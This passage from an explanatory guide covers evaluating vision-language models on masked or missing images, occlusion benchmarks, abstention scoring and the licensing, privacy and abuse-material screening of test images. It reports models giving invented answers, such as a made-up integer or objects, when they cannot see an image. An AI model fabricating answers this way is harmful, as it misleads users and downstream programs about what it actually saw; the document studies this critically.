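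For the third case, a developer can change the format so that the model can follow the instructions and still report the problem, as in "Output an integer, or NO IMAGE if you can't see a chart". This matters most when another program reads the output, which is a common reason for demanding a bare integer. That program will accept an invented 7, whereas a reply in the wrong format would at least cause a visible error. The behaviour is therefore still harmful, although OpenAI's explanation makes it easier to understand.

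### Deception tests on real conversations

The deception evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) use real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The model being tested replaces the last reply with its own, and an automatic system labels that reply for various kinds of deceptive behaviour. These evaluations don't include the missing-chart test.

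This method estimates how often a problem would occur in ordinary use, but it is a weak test of rare situations. If one conversation in a thousand had a missing image, and the model's failure rate in those conversations rose from 34% to 89%, the overall failure rate would rise by only about 0.05 percentage points. That increase would be almost impossible to notice, although nearly nine in ten users with a failed upload would now get an invented answer.

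Removing details can also cause labelling errors. OpenAI found an apparent increase in fabricated facts with GPT-5.5 but suspects that removing identifying details caused some false positives. A grader that can't see what the user supplied may have trouble telling a sound reply from an invented one.

The cards contain one related result, from health conversations. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2, and it lists poorer context-seeking when information may be missing as one of GPT-5.4's main weaknesses. A model that seldom asks for missing details may also be less likely to ask for a missing scan, though these results don't cover missing images. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. This general description of its own model doesn't establish how often the model reports a missing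 image.

### Offering "unknown" as an answer

If a question allows only "yes" or "no", a model can't abstain without breaking the rules. Lan and colleagues therefore repeated their POPE test with "unknown" as a third option. The table shows how often each model chose it:

| Model | Intact picture (%) | 75% noise (%) | Three quarters black (%) | All black (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1 | 81 | 5 | 0 |
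| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 78 | 9 | 0 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 1 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Offering the option made little difference for most models. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B used it often when noise covered the picture, but never when the picture was entirely black.

Lan and colleagues label the last condition "no image", but every model received a black picture because some of them don't accept a request without one. This affects how to interpret the 0% for Qwen3-VL-32B, which answered "no" every time. If asked whether the image contains a baseball glove, "no" is literally true of a black rectangle. Noise looks like something covering a scene, so "unknown" is the natural answer for a noise image. The model may have been making a reasonable distinction between an empty picture and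 an obscured one.

The AMBER descriptions support this reading. When Qwen3-VL-32B had to describe black pictures, only 5.1% of its descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the original, compared with 95.5% for the 8B model. So the model that never chose "unknown" for a black picture seldom invented objects in one either. (Lan and colleagues warn that extreme AMBER results may partly reflect quirks of the models or the scoring.)

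Gemma-3-12B answered "yes" to 36% of the questions about black pictures, whether or not the object had been in the original. These answers are harder to excuse because a black picture contains no objects.

The third option also changes what accuracy means. With 75% noise, Qwen3-VL-32B got 60% of the questions right when it had to answer "yes" or "no", but only 15% when it could choose "unknown". With "unknown" available, it attempted only 19% of the questions and got about four fifths of those right. If it gave the same answers to those questions when it had to choose, it must have got about 56% of the others right, which is close to chance. Its abstentions were therefore mostly well placed, and scoring by accuracy alone would penalise the model for them.

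Gemma-3-12B abstained almost as often under the same noise, but it answered "yes" to every question it attempted, and only about 60% of those answers were right.

### What counts as abstention

Different scoring rules can produce very different rates from the same replies. Suppose a tester asks "What colour is the London bus?" 100 times without an image and gets the replies below. The counts are invented. The first rule is the one GPT-5 applied for Phantom-0, and the second is a literal reading of OpenAI's description of the GPT-5.2 test.

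| Reply | Count | No disclaimer or uncertainty | Attempts an answer | Doesn't mention the missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red." | 40 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| "Probably red." | 25 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "I can't see an image, but London buses are usually red." | 15 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| "Please attach the image." | 15 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Empty reply | 5 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Failure rate | | 45% | 80% | 70% |

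"Probably red" shows the weakness of the first rule, because it expresses doubt about the colour but lets the user believe the model has looked at the bus. The second rule is too strict about the third reply, which tells the user exactly what the model has and hasn't seen and may be more helpful than a bare request for the image. The third rule comes closest to testing what matters after a failed upload, although under it an empty reply scores as badly as an invented one.

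Asadi and colleagues treated empty replies inconsistently. They grouped these replies with refusals in the medical trial, but under the Phantom-0 rule, an empty reply would probably count as a mirage because it contains no disclaimer. Publishing the number of replies of each kind would let readers apply whichever rule suits their purpose.

A model that answered every question with "Please attach the image" would pass under all three rules but be useless. The tester should therefore ask the same questions with the images present and count how often the model wrongly claims that it can't see them. Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for only 1% of Lan and colleagues' intact pictures, so the noise, rather than a habit of avoiding the question, explains why it chose "unknown" 81% of the time under noise.

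## When is an unchanged answer a sign of good vision?

Most photographs contain partly hidden objects, such as a bicycle behind a parked car or a chair under the person sitting on it. A model that asked for a better picture whenever something was hidden would be useless on most of them. Someone who sees handlebars and a front wheel sticking out from behind a car says "bicycle" without hesitation. A model that does the same is using the visible half well, and a tester who takes its unchanged answer as a sign that it ignored the image is wrong.

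Occlusion robustness, the ability to answer from what remains visible, is possible because natural images are redundant. The earlier formula for the information that an image adds also works for the hidden part alone, with Q for the question and A for the answer:

I(A; hidden | Q, visible) = H(A | Q, visible) − H(A | Q, visible, hidden).

For the bicycle this is almost zero, so even a perfect observer would give the same answer with and without the mask. A model that ignores the image also gives the same answer, but its answer doesn't depend on the visible part either.

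Some of the visible evidence of what an object is lies outside the object. A shape in a bike rack is more likely to be a bicycle than the same shape on a dining table, so a model that takes the rack into account is using the image.

Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, measured how much of a picture can disappear before recognition fails. They covered photographs of 16 kinds of object with randomly placed circles, leaving between 7% and 100% visible, and tested 27 people and 24 image classifiers. Several classifiers beat the people on the partly hidden pictures, especially classifiers whose training had paired images with text. The people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, so they might well have won with more time. (The classifiers only choose a category, so the result may not carry over to models that write answers.)

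When classifiers trained on images alone made mistakes, they often answered "clock" or "bottle", which look a little like the circular masks. Those trained with text were more likely to confuse dogs with bears or trucks with cars, as people do. The first kind of mistake looks like the missingness bias described earlier, and the second looks like a response to the parts of the object that were still visible.

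### Counting objects behind a box

*CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can count objects when some are hidden. Each picture shows objects in a regular pattern, such as cans in a grid, with a black box over some of them. The testers tell the model to assume that the pattern continues behind the box and ask for the total number of objects. The correct total is the same with and without the box, so they want the model to give that answer in both cases.

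The benchmark has 924 photographs and 1,250 synthetic pictures of 5 to 15 dots or squares. The error on each picture is

|true count − answer| / (true count + answer),

and the score is the average, as a percentage. Answering 15 when there are 20 objects gives an error of 14%, and a reply with no clear number counts as 100%.

| Model | Photographs, no box (%) | Photographs, box (%) | Synthetic, no box (%) | Synthetic, box (%) |
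|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| Molmo | 25.9 | 32.5 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| InternVL2 | 26.2 | 32.9 | 16.4 | 17.6 |

Three students did the task on 100 pictures of each kind with the box in place. Their errors were 3.8% on the photographs and 0.9% on the synthetic pictures. The four models averaged 26.8% and 15.0% on the same pictures.

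The errors in the last column of the table can be compared with those of two crude strategies. A model that counted the visible shapes perfectly and ignored the hidden ones would have an error of about 16%, because the pictures contain 10 shapes on average and the box hides 2.7 of them. A model that ignored the picture and always answered "10" would have an error of about 14%, if all the totals from 5 to 15 are equally common. InternVL2 and Molmo did worse than both. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL did better, so they probably inferred some of the hidden shapes. But a bias toward certain numbers may also have lowered their errors. Pothiraj and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave 8, 9, 10 and 12 too often, and Qwen2-VL gave 5 and 10 too often. Guesses near 10 tend to have small errors when the totals centre on 10.

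On the photographs, GPT-4o's error rose by only 1.4 points when the box was added. This small rise may not reflect good inference, because the error measure ignores direction. A model that tends to overcount can miss some objects behind the box and end up closer to the truth. On 149 of the photographs, the box raised the error of CountGD, a specialised counter that detects only visible objects, from 3.2% to 10.3%, but CountGD still beat all four vision-language models. When Pothiraj and colleagues put CountGD's visible count in the models' prompts, the models improved but remained worse overall than CountGD alone, so the amounts they added for hidden objects made the counts less accurate overall.

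Much of the models' error was unrelated to the box. When the prompt listed the coordinates of the visible objects as text, the average error of three models on the covered photographs fell from 25.7% to 17.3%. Listing the hidden objects too lowered it to 10.0%, and to 2.9% for GPT-4o. Inpainting the covered area lowered the average only to 23.2%, partly because the software sometimes failed to continue the pattern.

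These models date from 2024, and newer models are better at plain counting. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 92.8% on the *Object Counting Benchmark*, the software vendor Roboflow's own test, updated in November 2026. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that the best vision-language models often match or beat specialised counters, including on partly hidden objects, when the prompt tells them to locate each object first. Current models would probably do much better on CAPTURe than GPT-4o did, but neither source gives their CAPTURe scores.

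The newer *Counting Through Occlusion* (2025) trained a specialised counter, CountOCC, to count hidden objects as well as visible ones. On CAPTURe's photographs, CountOCC's average error in the number of objects was about 29% lower than CountGD's. On another benchmark, the paper also reports separate errors for the visible and hidden objects in each picture, which is useful because an overcount of one can cancel an undercount of the other in the total.

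### Describing the hidden part

O-Bench, the benchmark in *Beyond the Visible*, has 4,588 multiple-choice questions about single objects. The images started as photographs in which an object was fully visible. Software then generated a second object and pasted it into the scene, often partly over the first. The original photograph therefore shows exactly what is hidden. The questions ask whether an object is partly covered, how much of it is covered, what the whole object looks like, and what follows from that, such as how many tyres a truck has.

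Gemini-2.5-Pro scored highest of the 22 models, averaging 62.2% over the five tasks. Three people averaged 89.6%, and chance is 35%. The three models tested both with and without reasoning before answering each scored about five points higher with it.

On questions about the whole object's appearance, the models averaged 57.3% accuracy when less than a fifth of the object was hidden and 36.8% when at least two fifths was hidden. Chance was 25%. Some decline is expected from anyone who uses the visible part, but people answered 91.3% of these questions correctly across all levels of hiding, so the pictures usually contained enough evidence and the models failed to use it.

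Many models were also close to chance at detecting that anything was hidden. For example, they tended to answer no when asked whether a bottle was partly covered. A model that treats the visible part of an object as the whole can't recognize that it should infer the rest, and its confidence won't reflect the missing information.

### Likely or certain?

CAPTURe tells the model that the pattern continues, but ordinary photographs come without that information. If a picture shows two mugs and a large box that could hide a third, "two" is a reasonable guess, although the picture only shows that there are at least two.

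*Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldScope, a benchmark built on the stricter standard. A claim is true if it holds in every complete scene that fits the visible evidence, false if it holds in none, and undetermined otherwise. Software computes the answers from computer-generated tabletop scenes, taking object size into account. If a narrow strip of the table is hidden, the number of pens is undetermined but the number of laptops is not, because a laptop wouldn't fit in the strip.

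For training, Wang and colleagues also made 4,800 groups of three scenes that look identical from one camera but hide different objects. In one group, an obstacle hides zero, one or two bottles. No model can distinguish these scenes using only that camera's view, however good its vision, so a model that gives an exact number of bottles is guessing even when it's right.

The paper's own model, trained to keep track of what each view rules out, got 64.3% of the test questions exactly right, compared with 39.5% for the same base model trained only on the questions and answers. The first model scored 50.4% on rooms that hadn't appeared in training.

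The same reply can meet one standard and fail the other. Someone who says "bicycle" after seeing half of one is almost certainly right, but a strict reader could object that the hidden half might be missing. The prompt should therefore make clear whether to give the most likely answer or only what the picture proves.

### Good use of the wrong clue

A model can also keep its answer because it relies on a poor visible clue. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, tested this by asking models which of two overlapping shapes in a drawing was in front. The correct answer is visible because the front shape interrupts the outline of the other. In one set of drawings, neither a shape's size nor its height in the picture indicated which was in front. Four of seven small open models still chose the lower shape 85–96% of the time, and only 52–64% of their answers were right.

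These models use the picture to determine which shape is lower. Covering the point where the outlines meet would probably leave their answers unchanged, but it would be wrong to call that either neglect of the image or competent inference. In photographs taken from eye level, the nearer of two objects on the ground is usually lower in the frame, so the shortcut of choosing the lower shape would often produce right answers and go unnoticed.

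### Do models and people depend on the same regions?

If people and a model both stop understanding a picture when the same part of it is hidden, the model is probably using the picture in roughly the way people do. For this reason, *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI Models*, a preprint from July 2026, covered a third of each picture at a time and compared 60 people with nine models released between 2017 and 2025. Half of its 200 pictures were film frames showing complex social behaviour, and half came from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs.

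One film frame shows people fleeing a fire while a woman looks back. Under one mask, human viewers and Google's Gemini still described a fire and an escape but no longer mentioned the woman. Under another, human viewers saw only a woman looking to the right in a busy street. Gemini also left out the fire, describing a woman in a red and white dress looking to the right, with blurred people behind her. A captioning model from 2017 described people sitting in a room.

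The researchers scored such cases by measuring how similar each masked description was to the description of the full picture. This gave three similarity scores for people and three for the model, one for each position of the mask. They counted a picture as a "spatial dependence error" if the correlation between the model's scores and people's scores was more than two standard deviations lower than the correlation between different people's scores.

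Newer models made fewer of these errors than older ones on the film frames, but about as many on the COCO photographs. The recent models had almost stopped missing, misnaming and inventing objects, but they still sometimes relied on different regions of the image than people did.

The result for any single picture is unreliable, because a correlation between two sets of three numbers is very noisy. For two unrelated sets, it exceeds 0.5 about a third of the time. The method is also weakest on redundant pictures, because their descriptions hardly change wherever the mask goes. The three numbers are then almost equal, and their order is mostly noise. This may be why the rate on the simpler COCO pictures didn't improve when everything else did.

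Relying on different regions than people do isn't necessarily a fault, either. Descriptions with this error averaged 0.56 in similarity to the best human description, compared with 0.71 for descriptions with no error and 0.38 to 0.47 for those with other errors. For example, a model may rely on the smoke in an image where people rely on the flames, and both will report a fire.

### A procedure for telling inference from neglect

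A tester who finds that an answer survives a mask can run three further checks:

1. Put the masked picture and the question to people, as in the test with the green bus. If most of them give the model's answer, the visible part supports it. Ask another group the question without any picture, to find out how much the wording gives away.
2. Replace the hidden object with an unlikely one, leave it uncovered, and ask the model again. If the model uses that part of the picture when it can see it, the answer will change.
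3. Cover the surrounding clues one after another, and record the model's confidence at each stage. It should fall as the evidence goes.

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen worktop with a sink in the middle, a tap behind it, a dish rack on one side and washing-up liquid on the other. The question is "What is set into the worktop?", and the options are a sink, a hob, a chessboard and "can't tell". A rectangle covers the sink but leaves the tap visible, and three models still answer "a sink". The table gives invented results for the full procedure. A different group of 20 people saw each version, and the figures for the models are the probabilities the models gave to "a sink".

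| Version | People who say "a sink" | Model E | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 20 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Sink covered | 18 of 20 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Sink and tap covered | 14 of 20 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Sink, tap, rack and liquid covered | 8 of 20 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| No picture | 7 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Chessboard in place of the sink, nothing covered | 0 of 20 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

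When only the sink is covered, "a sink" is a sound answer, since 18 of 20 people gave it. Model E reaches it the same way they do. Its confidence falls as each clue disappears, and it recognises the chessboard. Its confidence doesn't fall to zero, and shouldn't, because few things are set into worktops and the wording alone makes a sink fairly likely.

Model F says "a sink" whatever it receives, so its correct answer about the covered sink owes nothing to the picture.

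Model G would seem competent without the swap. It recognizes the tap and the dish rack as well as E does, but it relies on them more than on the object itself, so it will do well in ordinary kitchens but badly in unusual ones. Lan and colleagues' object swaps suggest that real models can behave like this, since LLaVA-1.5-7B still reported most of the replaced objects as present.

If the rectangle hides everything that the edit changed, the covered sink and the covered chessboard are the same picture. "A sink" is then the best answer to both, although it's false for one of them. The tester should therefore score answers about covered pictures against what people infer from those pictures, and use the true contents to score answers about the uncovered versions.

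A model's probability isn't the same kind of quantity as a share of 20 people, so a fall in it is more informative than its level. *Object Counting Across Modalities* cites evidence that vision-language models are consistently overconfident in their counts. When the probability is close to 1, the decision margin shows a fall in confidence more clearly. If a commercial model's probabilities aren't available, the tester can ask the question many times and count how often each answer comes up.

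Each version should also go into a new conversation. A model that has already written "there is a sink below the tap" may repeat it when the chessboard appears, and the tester could wrongly conclude that it ignored the image. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* kept a model's written reasoning and swapped in a picture with the opposite answer. On a scale where 100 means following the new picture completely, the answers of the seven small open models moved by only 2 to 9 points, compared with up to 77 points without written reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did follow the new picture.

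One kitchen scene isn't enough to judge a model. A share of 14 out of 20 people has a sampling error of about 10 percentage points, and the scene may be unusually easy to guess. Several dozen scenes would give a usable average, as long as the tester picks the objects and their replacements before seeing how any model answers.

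## How are public images chosen so that a test is safe to run and share?

A tester who needs several dozen pictures of kitchens or street scenes will usually look for them online. Most of the pictures there are public in the sense that anyone can view them, but permission to view a picture doesn't include permission to copy, alter or redistribute it. To use a picture of a green bus from a photographer's website, for example, the tester has to copy it, alter it by covering the bus, and redistribute both versions if other researchers are to repeat the test.

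Copyright generally gives the photographer control over all three, so the tester needs either a licence or a legal exception, such as fair use in the United States. Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) point out in *PASS* that exceptions for research and for training models don't exist everywhere and aren't always firmly established. An exception that covers the tester may not cover a colleague who downloads the test in another country, so a licence is safer for a test that others will use.

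### What the Creative Commons licences allow

Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation, publishes six standard licences that photographers can attach to their work. All six require anyone who shares the work to credit its creator (BY). Some also forbid commercial use (NC), forbid sharing adaptations (ND, for "no derivatives"), or require adaptations to be released under the same licence (SA, for "share alike").

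| Licence | Masking a copy for one's own tests | Publishing the masked copy |
|---|---|---|
| BY | Yes | Yes, with credit |
| BY-SA | Yes | Yes, with credit and under the same licence |
| BY-NC | Yes, if the use isn't commercial | Yes, with credit, if the use isn't commercial |
| BY-NC-SA | As for BY-NC | As for BY-NC, and under the same licence |
| BY-ND | Yes, under version 4.0 | Not if the masked copy is an adaptation |
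| BY-NC-ND | As for BY-ND, if the use isn't commercial | As for BY-ND, if the use isn't commercial |

The NonCommercial (NC) term depends on the purpose of the use, not on the user. A company can use an NC photograph for a noncommercial purpose, and a university that sells access to its benchmark may break the term.

The NoDerivatives (ND) term matters most for masked images. Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons BY-ND licence lets people make adaptations but not share them. Older ND licences don't allow adaptations at all unless a legal exception applies, so the tester also has to check the version number.

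Whether a masked copy is an adaptation depends on national copyright law. Usually, an altered image is an adaptation only if the changes are creative enough to qualify for their own copyright. A black rectangle that a script puts over a bus probably isn't creative enough. Inpainted scenery is harder to judge, so a tester who plans to publish it should avoid photographs with no-derivatives (ND) licenses.

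For simple masks, the tester can avoid the problem by publishing the unaltered photograph, which every ND licence allows, together with the coordinates and colour of the patch and a short script that draws it. Other researchers can then make the masked copies themselves. This also saves space when one photograph has 24 altered versions, as in the earlier design for the green bus. It doesn't work well for inpainting, because a different version of the software may paint a different street.

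An image's credit can spoil a test if the model sees it. A title such as "Green bus in the rain" could give away the answer to a question about the bus. Creative Commons licenses allow any reasonable form of credit, including a link to a page with the details, so the tester can keep titles and names in a separate file and give the image a neutral file name.

### The people in the picture

A photographer can license only her own rights. If she posts a picture of herself and a friend under a BY licence, she agrees not to use her own privacy rights to block the uses that the licence allows, but her friend has made no such agreement. Creative Commons licences don't cover other people's privacy or publicity rights, or guarantee that anyone in the picture signed a release. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) write in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that many dataset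 makers wrongly assume a Creative Commons licence takes care of privacy.

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a picture of an identifiable person is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if it is already public. Asano and colleagues note that data-protection law may still allow research on such pictures but generally requires researchers to use no more data than they need. For example, the faces of people waiting for a bus aren't needed for a question about its colour, so an equally good photograph of a bus with no one waiting is a better choice.

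Some test questions need pictures of people, and the most reliable course is to ask those people for consent. Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI did this for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people pictured signed consent forms that described how others would use the data, and they can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. The median payment was twelve times the local minimum wage. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets of people. Only four of these mentioned consent, and seven of the 27 had been withdrawn by their makers.

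Images collected with consent still carry risks and restrictions. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, by Hutiri and Hoag (2025), warns that nobody can guarantee participants' anonymity, because their pictures are public. The project also excluded residents of mainland China and four US states, including California and Texas, probably because of local rules on biometric data. Users may not train models on FHIBE except to detect or reduce bias, but this doesn't rule out masked-image tests, which only evaluate models.

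### Starting with 1,000 images

Most testers can't pay for a new dataset, so they will choose from existing photographs. The table follows a hypothetical pool of 1,000 images returned by a search for street scenes, kitchens and shops under Creative Commons licences.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Source and licence record | 310 | 690 |
| People and identifying details (software) | 205 | 485 |
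| Illegal or disturbing content (software) | 6 | 479 |
| Duplicates | 37 | 442 |
| Human review | 31 | 411 |
| Questions that a privacy mask has spoiled | 7 | 404 |
| Documentation | 0 | 404 |
| Removal on request, first year | 3 | 401 |

The loss was much greater than 60% for PASS, a dataset of pictures without people that Asano and colleagues made for training models. They began with 100 million photographs from Flickr, of which 17 million had a BY licence. Removing corrupted files and single-colour pictures left about 10 million of those, and removing pictures in which software found a face or a person left about 6 million. The researchers then took no more than 80 pictures from any one photographer, drew a random sample, and had people check it. The finished dataset has 1,440,191 images.

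Asano and colleagues were surprised by how many of the downloaded files were a single colour throughout. A masked-image test uses blank images like these on purpose. If a few of them get into the unmasked condition, the model will seem to read images poorly or invent details when it was only given a blank file.

### Checking the source and licence

In the invented pool, the first step removes almost a third of the images. Some come from web pages that no longer exist, and others have a different licence from the one shown in the search results, which Creative Commons warns can be misleading. The step also removes photographs with NoDerivatives (ND) licences, because the tester plans to use inpainting.

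The hardest cases are photographs that may not belong to the person who posted them. The licences don't guarantee ownership, and anyone can attach one to a picture they found elsewhere. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, may turn up an older copy under someone else's name. A photograph that mostly shows a poster, a painting or a television screen has a related problem, because the photographer's licence doesn't cover someone else's work in the picture.

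For each image kept, the tester records its source page, the creator's name, the licence and its version, and the date of the check. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so if a photographer stops offering a picture under one, people who already have the picture may go on using it. A dated record helps them show that the picture was offered under that licence.

### Finding faces, number plates and documents

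People appear in photographs of almost anything. Only three of the 1,000 categories in the main ImageNet set are kinds of people, but when Yang, Yau and colleagues marked every face for *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), they found 562,626 faces, in 17% of the 1.43 million images.

They ran Amazon's face detector first and then paid workers to correct its results. To test this process, they checked 50 images from each of 20 categories that they expected to be difficult. In the ten with the most faces, such as volleyball and basketball, the detector had missed 43 faces in 500 images, and 19 were still missing after the workers' corrections. In the other ten, all mammals, the detector had marked 104 things that weren't human faces, including 32 in the 50 images of gorillas. Both kinds of error should be much rarer in ordinary photographs. A missed face leaves someone's face visible,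 and a false detection may cause the animal that the question is about to be blurred.

Besides faces, a tester should look for other details that can identify someone, such as number plates, name badges, computer screens, letters, bank cards, medicine labels, tattoos and reflections of the photographer. Many cameras and phones also write the time and place into the image file, and about 552,000 of the images in PASS came with a location. This information is easy to remove from the file, but the link that credits the photographer may lead to a page that still shows it.

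Once the software has found an identifying detail, the tester can drop the image or hide the detail. The usual way to hide a face is to blur it, but Yang and colleagues stress that blurring gives no formal guarantee of privacy, because people and software may still recognise someone from clothing or height. Asano and colleagues point out that if the image is public, a reverse image search on the blurred copy can also lead to the original, where the face is visible. They therefore left people out of PASS completely.

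In FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues used generated scenery to paint over bystanders and details such as number plates and credit cards, then checked every image by hand. This removes the whole bystander, including clothes and tattoos. FHIBE's pictures also came directly from the participants, so fewer of them have a public original that someone could find.

In the invented pool, the software flags 245 of the 690 images. The tester drops 205 and keeps the other 40, in which the only problem is a small number plate or a distant passer-by that inpainting can remove.

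### When a privacy mask hides the answer

A privacy mask hides part of a picture, as a region mask does, and it can affect the answer in the same way. Yang and colleagues measured this by training 15 image classifiers on ImageNet with and without blurred faces. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the classifier's five best guesses.

| Category | Share of the object that faces cover (%) | Drop in accuracy (points) |
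|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 categories | not reported | 0.4 |
| Snorkel | 30.5 | 6.0 |
| Mask | 24.8 | 8.7 |
| Harmonica | 29.1 | 8.9 |

The average drop is small because most images have no face, and because blurring a driver's face doesn't make the car harder to recognise. But people hold harmonicas to their mouths, so blurring the face also blurs the harmonica. Covering the faces in plain grey instead of blurring them raised the average drop to 0.7 points.

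These figures probably understate the effect on a vision-language model that was not trained on the blurred pictures, because Yang and colleagues, like Hooker and colleagues, trained new classifiers on the altered pictures.

Hiding private details interferes most with a test when the question is about those details. VizWiz is a collection of photographs that blind people took with their phones, along with the questions they wanted answered. Someone who photographs a medicine bottle to find out what it contains may also capture their own name on the label without knowing it. If the tester covers the label, the picture is safe to share but no longer contains the answer, so the answer key has to change to "I can't tell".

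Inpainting can cause a less obvious error by changing the correct answer to a question. Removing a passer-by, for example, lowers the answer to "How many people are there?" by one. The tester should therefore write or check the answers using the edited picture.

A privacy mask can also distort the comparison between the masked and unmasked versions. For example, the unmasked picture of a bus may contain a blurred number plate, which the region mask hides along with the rest of the bus. If the model was responding to the blur, the result will look like an effect of hiding the bus. The control mask over an empty part of the street doesn't correct for this, because it leaves the blurred plate visible.

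For these reasons, the tester in the example compares every privacy mask with the region needed to answer the question. The two overlap in 7 of the remaining edited images, so the tester removes those images. The tester could instead keep them and ask about something else, such as the number of wheels.

### Illegal and disturbing content

Child sexual abuse material is the worst thing a collection of web images can contain, and it is illegal to possess in most countries. The best-known case is LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.8 billion links to images with captions, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, had filtered it for illegal content before publishing it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* announced that the dataset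 still contained hundreds of known abuse images. The full report is Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once. Its first statement on the findings pointed out that the dataset contained only links to images. But David Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset through those links had abuse material, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it.

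In August 2024, LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. To clean the dataset, LAION used hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from a file or a web address. Identical files always have the same hash. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied the hashes of about 16 million known abuse images, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. LAION compared them with hashes it had calculated for its own images the year before, so nobody had to open a picture. It found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 links that the Stanford investigation had reported as still working.

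LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on the links to material that its partners knew about, since many of the links were probably dead. It also says that the figure refutes claims that the dataset had many thousands of such links. The search can't support that conclusion because it can't rule out unreported images or altered copies. A list of hashes covers only images that investigators have already found, and the kind of hash LAION used changes completely if someone resizes the picture or saves it again.

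LAION advises other dataset makers to get hash lists from expert organisations, because even the best filters aren't reliable enough alone. It still used a filter as an extra precaution, and removed about 65 million links that both an image classifier and a keyword list had flagged. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported as exposing private information about children, although inspection had confirmed only some of them.

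The matches are about one link in 2.6 million. If the invented pool were a random sample of LAION-5B, the chance that it contained a known abuse image would be about 1 in 2,600. But a pool from a particular search isn't a random sample, and even one such image would be serious. The hash check should run as soon as the files arrive, before anyone looks at them. A small team that can't get the lists could start from a collection that its makers have already checked, as Sony AI did for FHIBE with a list from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A reviewer who still comes across suspected abuse material should report it to the police or the national hotline, and should not copy it or send it to a colleague.

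In the pool, the check finds no match, and a filter removes six violent or sexual images. Legal but disturbing pictures matter in a masked-image test because people also have to look at them when they check what the masked versions still show. A company's model may also refuse to discuss them. But a strict filter can remove pictures of wounds from a medical test or statues from an art test, so a tester in those fields needs to look at what the filter rejected.

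### Duplicates

Hashes also find exact copies of a file. Finding near-duplicates, such as two photos of one kitchen taken a second apart, takes software that compares how pictures look. The tester keeps the copy with the better licence record.

Duplicates make a test look larger than it is. If a model recognises a tap in one of two near-identical kitchen photos, it will almost certainly recognise it in the other, so the second photo adds hardly any evidence but still narrows the confidence interval. Duplicates can also reveal a hidden object, if one photo shows the sink that a mask covers in the other. And if a person in the picture later asks for its removal, any overlooked copy will stay in the test.

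### Human review

People then check every remaining image. In PASS, annotators looked for people, body parts, names, identity documents, number plates, signatures and offensive content. They flagged about 30,000 images, or about 2% of those that had passed the face and person detectors.

One reviewer may not be enough. For a rough estimate, suppose the software in the invented example finds 90% of the images with an identifying detail. It flagged 245, so there were about 272, and it missed about 27. A reviewer who notices 80% of those would miss about five. A second reviewer who works separately and is equally careful would reduce that to about one. In practice the second reviewer will help less, because both are likely to overlook the same things, such as a face reflected in a kettle.

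The reviewers remove 31 images, 26 because of a detail that the software missed and five because of other faults, such as a watermark across the object in the question.

Reviewers should see the pictures at full size, because a letter on a kitchen table may be unreadable in a small preview but legible to a model that receives the full file. If the test uses smaller pictures, the tester can publish only those to reduce the risk of exposing private details.

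### Documentation and removal on request

In the example, documentation removes no images because the tester recorded the sources at the start, but the tester still has to describe the whole set. Hutiri and Hoag's datasheet for FHIBE is a useful model. It describes what the dataset contains, which pictures the project left out (those without provable consent and those that prominently show other people's logos or copyrighted work), how the project checked for illegal content, which uses it forbids, and what risk of identification remains. Documentation for a masked-image test should also give the coordinates and fill of every mask, including the privacy masks, so that other researchers can tell privacy masks from test masks.

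The documentation also needs a contact address for people who find themselves in a picture. Photographers can't withdraw a Creative Commons licence, but they can ask to have their names removed. People in the photograph never gave a licence, and may have a legal right to have the picture removed. The simplest policy is to remove a picture whenever anyone with a plausible reason asks. Disputing these requests would gain little, because removing three of 404 images, with one question each, would change a score of 75% by at most 0.6 points.

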